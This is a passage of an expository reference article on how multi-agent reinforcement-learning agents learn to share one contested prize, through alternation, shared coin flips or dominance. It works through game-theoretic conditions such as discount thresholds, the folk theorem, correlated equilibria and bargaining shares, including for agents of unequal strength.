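# How reinforcement-learning agents come to share a contested resource: alternation, coin flips and unequal strength

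## The problem of one prize and several learners

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns from rewards how to act. When several agents compete for a resource that only one can have at a time, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may fight over the resource indefinitely, or they may arrive at a convention, a regular way of settling who gets it. Each agent does best to follow the convention as long as the others do. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical examples of wireless devices contending for a channel, traffic at an intersection and jobs waiting for one slot on a computing cluster.

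The problem needs only two agents and a very small grid. Suppose the agents stand at opposite ends of a row of nine squares, with a prize on the middle square. At each step, an agent either moves one square forward or waits. The first to reach the middle takes the prize, the round ends, and both return to their ends for the next round. If they arrive together, they collide and neither gets anything.

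Over many rounds this race can go several ways. In an open contest neither agent yields, and two equally fast agents collide every time. Under a dominance convention the same agent always takes the prize while the other always holds back. Under alternation the agents take turns winning, so each of n agents wins once every n rounds. Under a coin-flip convention a random event that all the agents see, such as a lamp that shines red or green before the start, decides who goes and who waits. The event must be shared because two agents that each tossed a private coin would make the same choice half the time, and would then either both go or both wait.

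When prizes can appear in more than one place, the agents may also divide the territory, each taking whatever falls on its own side. This convention overlaps with the others. The agent on the left dominates if the prize always falls there, but if the prize falls left or right at random, its position decides who gets it, as a coin flip would.

### How the agents learn

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. The rule that takes it from states to actions is its policy, which may be deterministic (one action for each state) or stochastic (a probability for each action). The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

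G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much a prize in the next round can make up for yielding in this one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away.

Where the designer ends an episode also affects whether an agent can gain by taking turns. An episode is a stretch of play after which the environment resets, and the return includes no rewards from after the reset. If each race is a separate episode, the return leaves out the next race, so the agent gains nothing by yielding now to win later, however close the discount factor γ is to 1.

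Many of the experiments on sharing use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and after each step it shifts that estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent there, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate for "go" is 0, and going earns a reward of 3 and ends the episode, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.9. Tabular Q-learning stores these estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle much larger sets of states.

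An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it might never discover that another action was better. In the common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random with probability ε and follows its estimates the rest of the time. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, started their agents on purely random play and lowered ε steadily until episode 8,500 of 10,000. In a contest over one prize, a random step by one agent can cause a collision even after the two have settled on who goes.

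Q-learning converges on the correct values for a single learner with finitely many states and actions, under certain conditions on the learning rate (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*). This guarantee no longer holds when there is a second learner. The usual model for several learners is the Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. The race on nine squares is a Markov game whose states are the positions of the two agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues study a close relative, the Honey-Jar Game, in which each of n agents moves a step towards the prize or stays put. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small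 fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

An independent learner ignores most of this structure. It learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the two-agent case, the probability of passing from state s to state s′ after its own action a is then

T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where b runs over the other agent's actions and π₂ is the other agent's policy. As long as the other agent keeps learning, π₂ changes, and the environment that the first agent faces changes with it. Values that it learned against a rival who used to yield are wrong once that rival has taken to racing, and the guarantee of convergence lapses. Independent learning may still work in practice, but whether it does is a matter for experiment.

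*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. This creates a difficulty when there is only one prize, because two copies of a deterministic policy that observe exactly the same thing will choose the same action, so both go or both wait. One can yield to the other only if something distinguishes them: a different starting position, a label, a different history, or a random draw.

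### Chicken and the Battle of the Exes

Game theory reduces the race to one simultaneous choice. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can either swerve and yield the road or drive on to claim it. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Yield | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Take** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

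The order of a player's payoffs defines the game Chicken. Taking while the other yields is best, followed by mutual yielding, then yielding alone, and a crash, when both take, is worst.

The second game comes from Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, who called it the Battle of the Exes. A couple has split up. Both take their coffee break at the same time, and the town has two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets a and the other gets b, with a > b > 0. If they run into each other, both get nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues set the payoffs at 3 and 2:

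| | Better shop | Worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Better shop** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Worse shop** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Chicken and the Battle of the Exes differ in how safe it is to yield. A player who yields in Chicken is sure of at least 1. In the Battle of the Exes neither choice guarantees anything, because the players have to choose different shops. If both yield by choosing the worse shop, both get nothing. Yielding is worse still in the Honey-Jar Game, where an agent that holds back gets zero for that round whatever the others do, and can make up for it only in later rounds. Results from one of these games therefore cannot be assumed to hold in the others.

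The payoffs of 3 and 2 also put a figure on each of the possible outcomes for two players, A and B.

| Outcome | Winners over six rounds | Average payoff per round (A, B) | What the players act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | none | 0, 0 | the prize alone |
| Dominance by A | A A A A A A | 3, 2 | a fixed role |
| Alternation | A B A B A B | 2.5, 2.5 | the previous winner |
| Coin flip | for example A B B A B A | 2.5, 2.5 in the long run | a shared random signal |
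| Division of territory | depends on where the prize falls | 2.5, 2.5 if it falls equally often on each side | the position of the prize |

The two players together earn the full 5 points a round under every convention, so total reward can't be used to distinguish dominance from alternation. If the players' individual totals are equal, the order of wins is needed to distinguish alternation from a coin flip. Two players who each choose a shop at random, with equal probability, end up in different shops half the time and average 1.25 points each per round, which is a useful baseline for judging whether learning has achieved anything.

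Hawkins and Goldstone ran the game in two forms, on a screen where each player steered a marker towards one of two targets. In the ballistic form, each player picked a target in advance, without seeing the other's pick, and could not change course. This form was the payoff-table game with moving markers. In the dynamic form, the players watched each other move and could turn at any moment. Each target had a ring around it. If one player reached a target while the second was outside its ring, the first received that target's value and the second automatically received the value of the other target. If the second player was inside the ring, both got nothing.

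In the dynamic form, a player who sees the other heading for the better target can turn away, which settles the dispute within the round. People did collide less often in this form than in the ballistic one. But a low collision rate is weaker evidence of a convention in the dynamic form, because the players may be resolving each round on the spot, without any expectation that lasts into the next. A convention would appear as a pattern across rounds in who yields to whom and how early they yield.

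### What counts as emergent

A sharing rule is emergent, as the term is used here, if the agents learned it from their own rewards and the designer did not write it into the reward, the rules of the environment or the agents. Unlike vaguer definitions of emergence, this one can be checked. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) meets the condition on rewards in a harvesting game on a grid, because each agent is rewarded only for the resources it collects itself and there is no collective reward for cooperation. However, the agents also learn by a special trust-based method, so it is unclear how much of their restraint comes from that method.

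Tie-breaking rules are easy to mistake for learned conventions. A simulator needs a rule for when two agents reach a square at the same step. It may move the agents in a fixed order, so that the first on the list always gets the prize. The record of winners then looks like dominance, although neither agent has learned to yield. If the simulator instead picks the winner of each tie at random, the record looks like a coin-flip convention because each agent wins about half the time. But both agents still race every time, whereas under a real coin-flip convention the loser holds back because of the signal. The two can be told apart by removing the rule so that neither agent gets the prize in a tie, as in the Battle of the Exes. A learned convention survives this change, but if the pattern came from the tie-breaking rule, the agents just collide.

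Designers can also build fairness into the reward. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla gave their agents a form of loss aversion, which reduces an agent's reward when its partner has recently earned more. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the gap between the two agents' earnings over the last two rounds. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 and a weight of 0.5, the loser under dominance has earned 4 over two rounds and the winner 6, so the loser's reward of 2 shrinks to 1. Under alternation each has earned 5, so there is no penalty. Turn-taking appeared sooner with this term than without it. But the altered reward already favours equal shares over dominance, so turn-taking that depends on it is only partly emergent.

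A stable sharing rule lasts among learning agents because an agent that departs from it alone does no better, and often collides. Hawkins and Goldstone take their three criteria (efficiency, fairness and stability) from the game theorist Ken Binmore's social contract theory. But a sharing rule among learning agents can be called a "social contract" only loosely, since the agents have not consented to anything and no third party punishes a breach.

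### Why taking turns needs memory

Agents cannot take turns if every round starts in the same state, the environment responds to actions without randomness, and each agent has a fixed deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. In the first step of each round, the agents see the same state as in the previous round and choose the same actions. Those actions lead to the same second state, where the agents again choose as before, and so on to the end. Every round therefore has the same outcome. Such agents can still settle into dominance, where one agent wins every round, or they can collide in every round.

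For the winner to change from round to round, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The start may vary, as it did in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, where the better target appeared at random at the top or the bottom of the screen. If one player always went to the top and the other to the bottom, they would win in an irregular order without remembering anything. The policies may be stochastic, which changes the winner between rounds but cannot produce reliable alternation. Even if collisions never happened, ten independent fair draws would alternate perfectly with a probability of only 1 in 512. Or the agents may still be learning. Their estimates then reflect past rounds, so the prize can change hands during training and stop doing so once the policies are frozen. A test for alternation should therefore run with learning switched off.

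The remaining way is to give the agents a memory of earlier rounds. Murphy writes the policy in a repeated game as a function of the history of play, and an agent may use all of that history, the last few rounds or none of it. Two players can alternate by remembering only the last round. Each goes to the worse shop if it had the better one last time, and to the better shop if it did not. The Q-learners of Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla see the outcome of the previous round as high reward, low reward or tie, which is enough information for this rule. Ties are a problem because both agents remember the same thing. If both respond in the same way, they tie again and never begin to alternate.

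Papadopoulos and colleagues compare agents that see only positions with agents that also see who won the previous episode. They suggest that a memory of one episode is too short for more than three agents to rotate. That seems too pessimistic. If the agents have a fixed order and each goes when the one before it has just won, any number of them can rotate by knowing only the last winner, though they also need a rule for restarting after a tie. This doesn't show that they could find that order by trial and error. Papadopoulos and colleagues also remark that both kinds of agent could represent a rotating policy. This is hard to accept for the agents that see only positions, because every episode starts from the same positions and every move has a certain effect, so a fixed deterministic policy would repeat the same episode each time.

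### Unequal agents

So far the agents have been equals. A capability gap is a lasting difference between them. A faster agent on the nine squares reaches the prize first whenever it tries, so the collision that gives both agents a reason to settle never happens. A stronger agent may still collide, but it loses less from the collision. One agent may get more reward than the other from the same prize, or learn better because it has had more training, a larger network or a better-chosen learning rate. Hawkins and Goldstone removed the most obvious gaps by keeping the players' speeds constant and starting both at about the same distance from the two targets.

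Agents can also differ in memory, and whether they can still take turns depends on the form of the game. In the ballistic form with a fixed starting state, an agent with no memory and a deterministic policy makes the same choice every round, so its partner cannot take turns with it, however much the partner remembers. In the dynamic form, they can take turns even if only one of them has memory. That agent sets off at once in one round and waits in the next, and the other only has to respond to what it sees.

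## Theory: which sharing rules equal players can sustain

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it alone. In the Battle of the Exes, with its payoffs of 3 and 2, alternation is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched shops on any given day would run into the other and get nothing. Each day's outcome is an equilibrium of the single round. Any sequence of such days is also an equilibrium, whether the players take turns or the same one wins every time, and however little they care about the future. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, observes that the players can ignore a deviation and carry on with the sequence. The deviator has already lost that day's payoff, so no further punishment is needed.

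### Repaying the player who yields

Alternation is harder to sustain when a player would rather fight than go without. Suppose the prize is worth 4. If both players go for it, they fight, each wins half the time, and the fight reduces each player's payoff by 1. The average payoff from fighting is then 2 − 1 = 1.

| | Yield | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Take** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

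In a single round of this costly contest, taking is better whatever the other player does, so both fight and get 1 each. They would average 2 each if they alternated. But the player whose turn it is to yield gives up 1 in that round, which makes sense only if yielding brings it the next prize and refusing does not.

Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next (γ, used earlier, applies to single steps). Suppose that once anyone refuses to yield, both players fight in every later round. A player who yields gets nothing now, 4 in the next round, nothing in the round after that, and so on. This is worth

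4δ + 4δ³ + 4δ⁵ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ²)

A player who refuses to yield gets 1 in every round, which is worth 1 / (1 − δ). Yielding is at least as good if 4δ ≥ 1 + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The player whose turn it is to take has no reason to deviate, since yielding would earn it nothing. The threat to fight is credible because each player would fight in a single round anyway.

Permanent fighting is a harsh penalty for agents that explore, since one random step would end the sharing for good. Under a milder rule that works at the same threshold, the turn stays with its holder until the other player yields. A player who refuses gets 1 and faces the same choice in the next round. If refusing once brings no gain, neither does refusing repeatedly, and the pair loses only one round to an accidental fight.

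The condition δ ≥ 1/3 is harder for a learning agent to meet when rounds are longer. γ must be at least 0.76 if a round takes four steps, and at least 0.989 if it takes a hundred. If each round is a separate episode, δ is effectively zero.

A known last round also destroys alternation in the costly contest. Nobody can repay a player who yields in the last round, so both fight. The player due to yield in the second-to-last round then has no later reward to expect and fights too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Alternation survives in the coffee-shop game because no day's choice depends on a later reward. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) studies turn-taking in both kinds of game, those where the unequal outcome is an equilibrium of the single round and those where it is not.

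### The folk theorem

The threshold for alternation is an instance of a general result, the folk theorem, which applies when a game repeats with no known last round and the players can see what the others have done. Each player has a floor, the average payoff it could secure even if the others did their best to hold it down. Under the theorem, any division of payoffs that the game allows and that gives every player more than its floor can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, meaning that δ is close enough to 1.

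In the costly contest the floor is 1, since a player can always fight. The players could therefore also sustain a rotation in which A wins two rounds out of three, because B still averages 4/3. B would have to be more patient than under strict alternation, since it must sometimes yield twice in a row before it wins. By the same calculation as before, the threshold is about 0.77. The players could not sustain a dominance convention, however patient they were, because it would leave B with 0, which is below its floor. In the Battle of the Exes, dominance is as stable as alternation because the loser gets 2 every round, which is above its floor of 1.2.

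Under the folk theorem, strict alternation, two wins for A to one for B, and two wins each in a row are all equilibria for patient players. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of them over the others. Prisbrey (1993), in *A Bounded Rationality, Evolutionary Model for Behavior in Two Person Reciprocity Games*, treats having so many equilibria as a problem for theorists, and it is a problem here too.

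### A coin that both players see

To deal with rules that use a random signal, game theorists use the idea of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a device that draws a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to obey whenever the others obey. For two players, this means that for every action a that the device may recommend to a player, and every alternative a′,

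Σ_b p(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

where p(a, b) is the probability that the device draws a for this player and b for the other, and u is this player's payoff. A coin flip is a simple case, in which both players see the whole draw.

In the game of Chicken, a player gets 3 for taking alone, 2 if both yield, 1 for yielding alone and 0 if both take. A lamp shines red or green with equal probability before each round. Red means A takes and B yields, and green means the reverse.

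| Lamp | A's part | A obeys | A disobeys | B's part | B obeys | B disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | take | 3 | 2 | yield | 1 | 0 |
| Green | yield | 1 | 0 | take | 3 | 2 |

Each player loses 1 by disobeying the lamp, whichever colour comes up. The player who should yield would crash by taking the road, and the player who should take it would give up the higher payoff by yielding. Obeying gives each player 3 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2. Without the lamp, the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy has each of them taking the road with probability 1/2. They then crash in a quarter of the rounds and average 1.5 each.

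The lamp does not affect the payoffs and works in a single round, without memory or patience. In the costly contest, the coin flip also needs repetition, with fighting as the threat, because a player told to yield gets 0 by obeying and 1 by fighting. A player who obeys gets 0 now and averages 2 in each later round, which matches or beats fighting only if δ ≥ 1/2. Alternation requires only δ ≥ 1/3, because the loser of one round is certain to win the next, while the loser of a coin flip may lose again.

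A fair coin also leaves the players less equal than alternation does. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, use a coin toss to distinguish between equal expected payoffs and equal actual payoffs. If the players flip a coin each round, their win totals typically differ by around ten after a hundred rounds, whereas under alternation they never differ by more than one.

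### Why fighting has to cost something

If the prize in the costly contest stays at 4 but a fight costs each player k, fighting pays 2 − k, while sharing by either rule still pays 2 on average. Alternation is then an equilibrium if δ ≥ (2 − k)/(2 + k), and the coin flip is one if δ ≥ (2 − k)/2.

| Cost of a fight to each player | Average payoff from fighting | Average payoff from sharing | Lowest δ for alternation | Lowest δ for a coin flip |
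|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

If fighting does no damage, wastes no time and always leaves someone with the prize, the players are in a zero-sum contest, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Equal players each get half the prizes by fighting, so sharing cannot raise their expected returns, and yielding is not worthwhile at any level of patience δ below 1. Taking turns would make each player's income steadier, but an agent that maximises its expected return gains nothing from that. A sharing convention therefore requires fighting to leave the players worse off overall, through damage, lost time or a prize that nobody gets.

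Suppose a designer sets up a simulator to give each tied prize to a randomly chosen agent, with no penalty for racing. The agents then gain nothing by sharing, so if they keep racing, they haven't failed to coordinate.

Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, state a similar condition for any symmetric game with two players and two actions. Let P₁₂ and P₂₁ be the payoffs of the two players when they choose differently, and P₁₁ the payoff to each in the better of the two outcomes where they choose alike. Alternation beats that outcome if

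P₁₂ + P₂₁ > 2P₁₁

They conjecture that players who repeat the game many times tend to alternate when this inequality holds and to settle on the same action when it does not. The inequality holds in the costly contest, since 4 + 0 is more than 2 × 1, but fails when the fight is free. In the Chicken example, 3 + 1 equals 2 × 2, so alternating is as good as both yielding every time. But both yielding is not an equilibrium of a single round, because either player could get 3 by taking instead.

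### Who goes first

So far the players have known which of them is A. If they don't know this, even a lamp is useless, because identical players respond to it in the same way. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that a public recommendation can, for example, give different roles to a man and a woman if both players know who is which, but not to two players with no known difference between them.

The players can break the symmetry between them by choosing at random until their choices differ. From then on they have different histories, so the same rule can give them different actions: "if I went to the better shop when we first differed, I go to the worse one next". Bhaskar credits this approach to Crawford and Haller, who used it in 1990 for coordination games in which the players have no conflict of interest.

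He also finds a gap in their argument. Once two such players have chosen differently, they can repeat their choices or swap them, and both plans give the same payoff. If one repeats and the other swaps, they choose the same action and miscoordinate again, so they face a second coordination problem no easier than the first.

Bhaskar argues that a small conflict of interest solves this second problem. He compares a "bourgeois" convention, under which the players keep the roles they first fall into, with an "egalitarian" one, under which they swap. Suppose two players meet in the Battle of the Exes for two rounds and do not discount. Under the bourgeois convention, the player who gets the better shop in the first round earns 6 in total and the other earns 4. Each therefore chooses the better shop too often, with probability 0.63, and they choose different shops in the first round only 47% of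 the time. Under the egalitarian convention, both earn 5 in total if they choose different shops in the first round. Neither has a reason to favour one shop, so they choose each with probability 1/2 and differ 50% of the time. Each player's expected total is 2.97 under the bourgeois convention and 3.10 under the egalitarian one.

The difference grows when the game has no end. With δ = 0.99 and permanent roles, each player chooses the better shop 98% of the time at the start, because so much depends on winning it. They take 26 rounds on average to make different choices for the first time, and each can expect only 2.00 per round. That is no more than the loser gets for yielding at once, so the delay cancels out the expected gain from competing for the better role. Players who expect to share equally first make different choices after two rounds on average, and each can expect 2.48 per round.

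If the player who yields gets nothing, permanent roles are worse still. A player who gave way once would get nothing ever after, so neither gives way. Kuzmics and colleagues study this game, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. They prove that in any equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, neither role can be worth more than 3/4 of the prize per round, counted from the start, even if the players have almost unlimited patience. More patient players fight longer over the better role, and the delay cancels what they would have gained from their patience.

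Bhaskar (2000), in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, concludes that among equilibria in which identical players use the same strategy, the efficient ones must be egalitarian. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, his proof requires some conditions on the payoffs and sufficiently patient players. The argument does not assume that players care about fairness. Equal shares are efficient because they leave less to fight over at the start. Dominance between equals is therefore stable once the roles exist, but players lose a lot in settling who dominates, unless a label or a starting position assigns the roles.

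Strict alternation slightly favours whoever wins first, because early prizes count for more, but other sequences can split the payoffs exactly equally. Bhaskar shows that in an endless game there are infinitely many such sequences if δ is above 1/2. At δ = 1/2 there is only one, in which whoever loses the first round where the players' actions differ wins all the later ones. Kuzmics and colleagues show that for very patient players the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A B B A B A A B, comes closer to equality than any repeating pattern. It gives each prize to the player who is behind so far. But no strategy with a finite number of internal states can produce the whole sequence, while alternation requires a player to remember only the last round. Kuzmics and colleagues predict that players will choose alternation, the simpler rule.

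Lau and Mui (2012) apply the same idea, randomising first and then taking turns, to several two-player, two-action games, including Chicken and one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, by Cigler and Faltings, extends it to any number of agents and resources.

With more agents, coordinating by random choice can take a long time. In the n-player game of Kuzmics and colleagues, there are n roles with different payoffs, and everyone gets nothing unless all n players choose different roles. If they choose at random, they all pick different roles with probability n!/nⁿ in each round. Two players need two rounds on average, three need 4.5, and ten need about 2,750. Agents that compete for a single prize can form a queue much faster. In each round, each of the m agents still without a place goes for the prize with probability 1/m. An agent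 that goes alone takes the next place in the queue and stops competing for one. Ten agents then need about 22 rounds on average, provided they can all see who went and already share this procedure.

### Alternation by evolution

The players in these models can work out an equilibrium in advance. Browning and Colman (2004) removed that ability in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of strategies written as strings of "genes", copies the successful ones more often, and varies them by random mutation and by splicing parts of two strings together. The strategies played four repeated games. In the Battle of the Sexes and in Leader, nearly the whole population came to carry genes for alternation. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategies evolved to cooperate at the same time,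 which in Chicken means that both yield. Browning and Colman also suggest how alternation might evolve without insight or communication between the players.

Leader resembles two cars waiting to pull out into a gap in traffic. Going first is best, following is second best, and both waiting is worse than either. The condition of Helbing and colleagues therefore always holds. It always holds in the Battle of the Sexes for the same reason, so the evolved alternation fits their conjecture.

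In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether alternation is better than simultaneous cooperation depends on the exact payoffs, and Helbing and colleagues object to treating simultaneous cooperation as the natural result in these games. They give two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone loses 300. If the lone defector gains 100, two players who take turns defecting lose an average of 100 each per round. If the lone defector gains 500, players who take turns gain an average of 100 each per round, which is better than mutual cooperation. The payoffs rank in the same order in both versions, so the type of game alone does not determine whether alternation should evolve.

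Other evolutionary models have mixed outcomes. In Prisbrey's model, turn-taking coexists in a single equilibrium with two other patterns, one of which is ordinary non-cooperative play. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* simulated animals that contest resources. When the resources had little value, some simulations ended in stable dominance and others in alternating roles.

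### Stable rules and learned rules

Evolution in these simulations also differs from learning by a single agent. A genetic algorithm compares whole strategies by how well they do, so an alternating strategy gets credit for the entire pattern. A reinforcement learner tries one action at a time against one partner and has to discover the pattern while that partner is also changing.

An equilibrium calculation shows whether one player would gain by leaving a rule that all players already follow, but not how they came to follow it. In the costly contest, fighting in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ. A learner that yields there gets 0 instead of 1, and it can discover the benefit of yielding only if its opponent happens to yield in the next round. The opponent has no reason to do so until it has learned the same rule. The obstacle is weaker in the two-agent Honey-Jar Game, where colliding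 and yielding both earn nothing and taking turns is an equilibrium. Even so, the Q-learners of Papadopoulos and colleagues alternated less than agents that moved at random.

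## Theory: how much inequality a sharing rule can bear

In the contest with a penalty for fighting, each player won half the fights. A stronger player wins more than half, so it gains more by fighting when it is its turn to yield. Whether it still shares depends on the size of the penalty, how patient the players are and how the rule divides the prizes. The worked example below is this reference's own calculation, not a published result.

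### A stronger player and a prize worth 1

Two players contest a prize worth 1 in every round, with no known last round. If both try to take it, the stronger player wins with probability q, and the fight reduces each player's payoff by c. In each cell, the stronger player's average payoff comes first.

| | Weaker yields | Weaker takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger yields** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Stronger takes** | 1, 0 | q − c, 1 − q − c |

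Both players know q. If either takes out of turn, they fight in every later round. The costly contest between equals is the case q = 1/2 and c = 1/4, with all its payoffs divided by 4.

Under alternation, yielding is worth δ/(1 − δ²) to the stronger player, by the same sum as in the costly contest. If it takes instead, it gets q − c in this round and every later one, which is worth (q − c)/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps to alternation only if

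δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ (q − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to q ≤ c + δ/(1 + δ)

Under a fair coin, yielding brings an average of 1/2 in each later round, so the stronger player obeys only if

(δ/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ (q − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to q ≤ c + δ/2

With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, alternation holds up to q = 0.574 and the fair coin up to q = 0.55. Alternation holds under slightly more inequality because the player that yields is sure to get the next round, which is also why it requires less patience between equals. As the players become more patient, the difference shrinks and both limits approach 1/2 + c, or 0.6 in this example. This is because a very patient player compares only average payoffs, which are half the prize from sharing and q − c from fighting.

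Impatience matters most near the limit. At q = 0.59, the stronger player does slightly better in the long run by alternating, which averages 0.5 per round, than by fighting, which averages 0.49. But when its turn to yield comes, it gives up the resource now and gets it back only in the next round. With δ = 0.9, yielding is worth the same as a steady 0.474 per round, which is less than the 0.49 from fighting, so the player fights.

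A more valuable prize lowers the limits, because the damage is smaller relative to the prize. For a prize worth v, both formulas use c/v in place of c. Doubling v from 1 to 2 lowers the limit for alternation from 0.574 to 0.524.

More damaging fights raise the limits, but they also weaken the threat that supports sharing. The weaker player's expected gain from fighting in a single round is 1 − q − c, so once q exceeds 1 − c it does better to yield, and a dominance convention is stable without any threat. With c = 0.4, a very patient stronger player would accept equal shares up to q = 0.9 to avoid permanent fighting, but the weaker player would rather yield than fight once q passes 0.6. Damaging fights can therefore support dominance as well as sharing. This may help explain why turn-taking evolved more readily in an earlier model by Crowley when fights were not very damaging, a result reported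 in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*.

### Weighted rotas and weighted coins

The players can also give the stronger one more than half the prizes. Suppose it wins two rounds and then yields one. When it yields, its next two prizes are one and two rounds away, and it keeps to the rota only if

q ≤ c + (δ + δ²)/(1 + δ + δ²)

The weaker player has to yield twice in a row. The first of those rounds is the harder one, because its next prize is still two rounds away. It yields then only if

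1 − q − c ≤ δ²/(1 + δ + δ²)

With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the rota holds for q from 0.601 to 0.731. Below 0.601, the weaker player wins too many fights to accept a third of the prizes.

This leaves a gap between 0.574 and 0.601 in which neither alternation nor the two-to-one rota holds. A weighted coin can fill it. If the coin gives the stronger player the prize with probability p, each player obeys when

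(q − c)/δ ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − q − c)/δ

At q = 0.59, any p between 0.545 and 0.655 works. A longer rota, in which the stronger player (S) and the weaker player (W) win in the order S S W S W, gives the stronger player three prizes in five and works for any p between 0.542 and 0.658.

| Rule | Stronger player's share | Range of q (from 0.5 up) | Past winners needed to know whose turn it is |
|---|---|---|---|
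| Fair coin | 1/2 | 0.500–0.550 | none |
| Alternation | 1/2 | 0.500–0.574 | last one |
| Coin weighted three to two | 3/5 | 0.540–0.640 | none |
| Rota S S W S W | 3/5 | 0.542–0.658 | last four |
| Coin weighted two to one | 2/3 | 0.600–0.700 | none |
| Rota S S W | 2/3 | 0.601–0.731 | last two |
| Dominance | all | 0.900 and above | none |

All the figures assume c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The rotas allow the stronger player a larger advantage than the matching coins do, because it gets its turn soon after yielding. They are no easier on the weaker player, which has to yield twice in a row.

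The range of workable coins has a width of 1 − (1 − 2c)/δ, which doesn't depend on q. If both players would fight in a single round, some weighted coin works whenever δ is at least 1 − 2c, which is 0.8 here. A gap in strength can therefore rule out equal sharing, but it need not rule out sharing under a rule with suitable weights. Agents that can only take strict turns, or that only see a fair coin, may fight even though another division would suit them both.

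### The share that bargaining would give

By the folk theorem, very patient players can sustain many divisions, with any share s for the stronger player between q − c and q + c. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects one of them. It maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If they fight when they do not agree, that product is

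[s − (q − c)] × [(1 − s) − (1 − q − c)] = c² − (s − q)²

The product is largest at s = q, where the stronger player gets the same fraction of the prizes as it would have won by fighting, and each player saves the cost c. At q = 0.59, a coin that gives the stronger player the prize 59% of the time produces this split without a fight. With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, a coin weighted by q is stable at any q from 0.5 up to the point where the weaker player stops fighting.

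If a fight would hurt one player more than the other, the solution shifts toward the player it would hurt less, by half the difference in harm. Suppose q is still 0.59, but a fight would lower the weaker player's payoff by 0.15 and the stronger player's by 0.05. The stronger player's share rises to 0.64. It benefits both because it would win more often and because a fight would hurt it less, even though the two never fight.

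The bargaining solution assumes that the players can make an agreement and rely on it. Independent learners can't do this unless their environment provides a way, so the solution is a benchmark for their shares, not a prediction of what they will learn. It also isn't a standard of fairness, because a player can get a larger share just by becoming more dangerous.

### Size and ownership in animal contests

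Biologists have studied similar questions in animals that fight over food, mates or territory. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can outperform once everyone in a population follows them. The animals in their contests have no shared history, so neither can repay a favour later.

In one of their models the larger animal wins a fight with probability x. The winner gains V and only the loser pays, through an injury that costs D. The smaller animal does best to retreat from a larger one that will fight if

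(1 − x)V < xD

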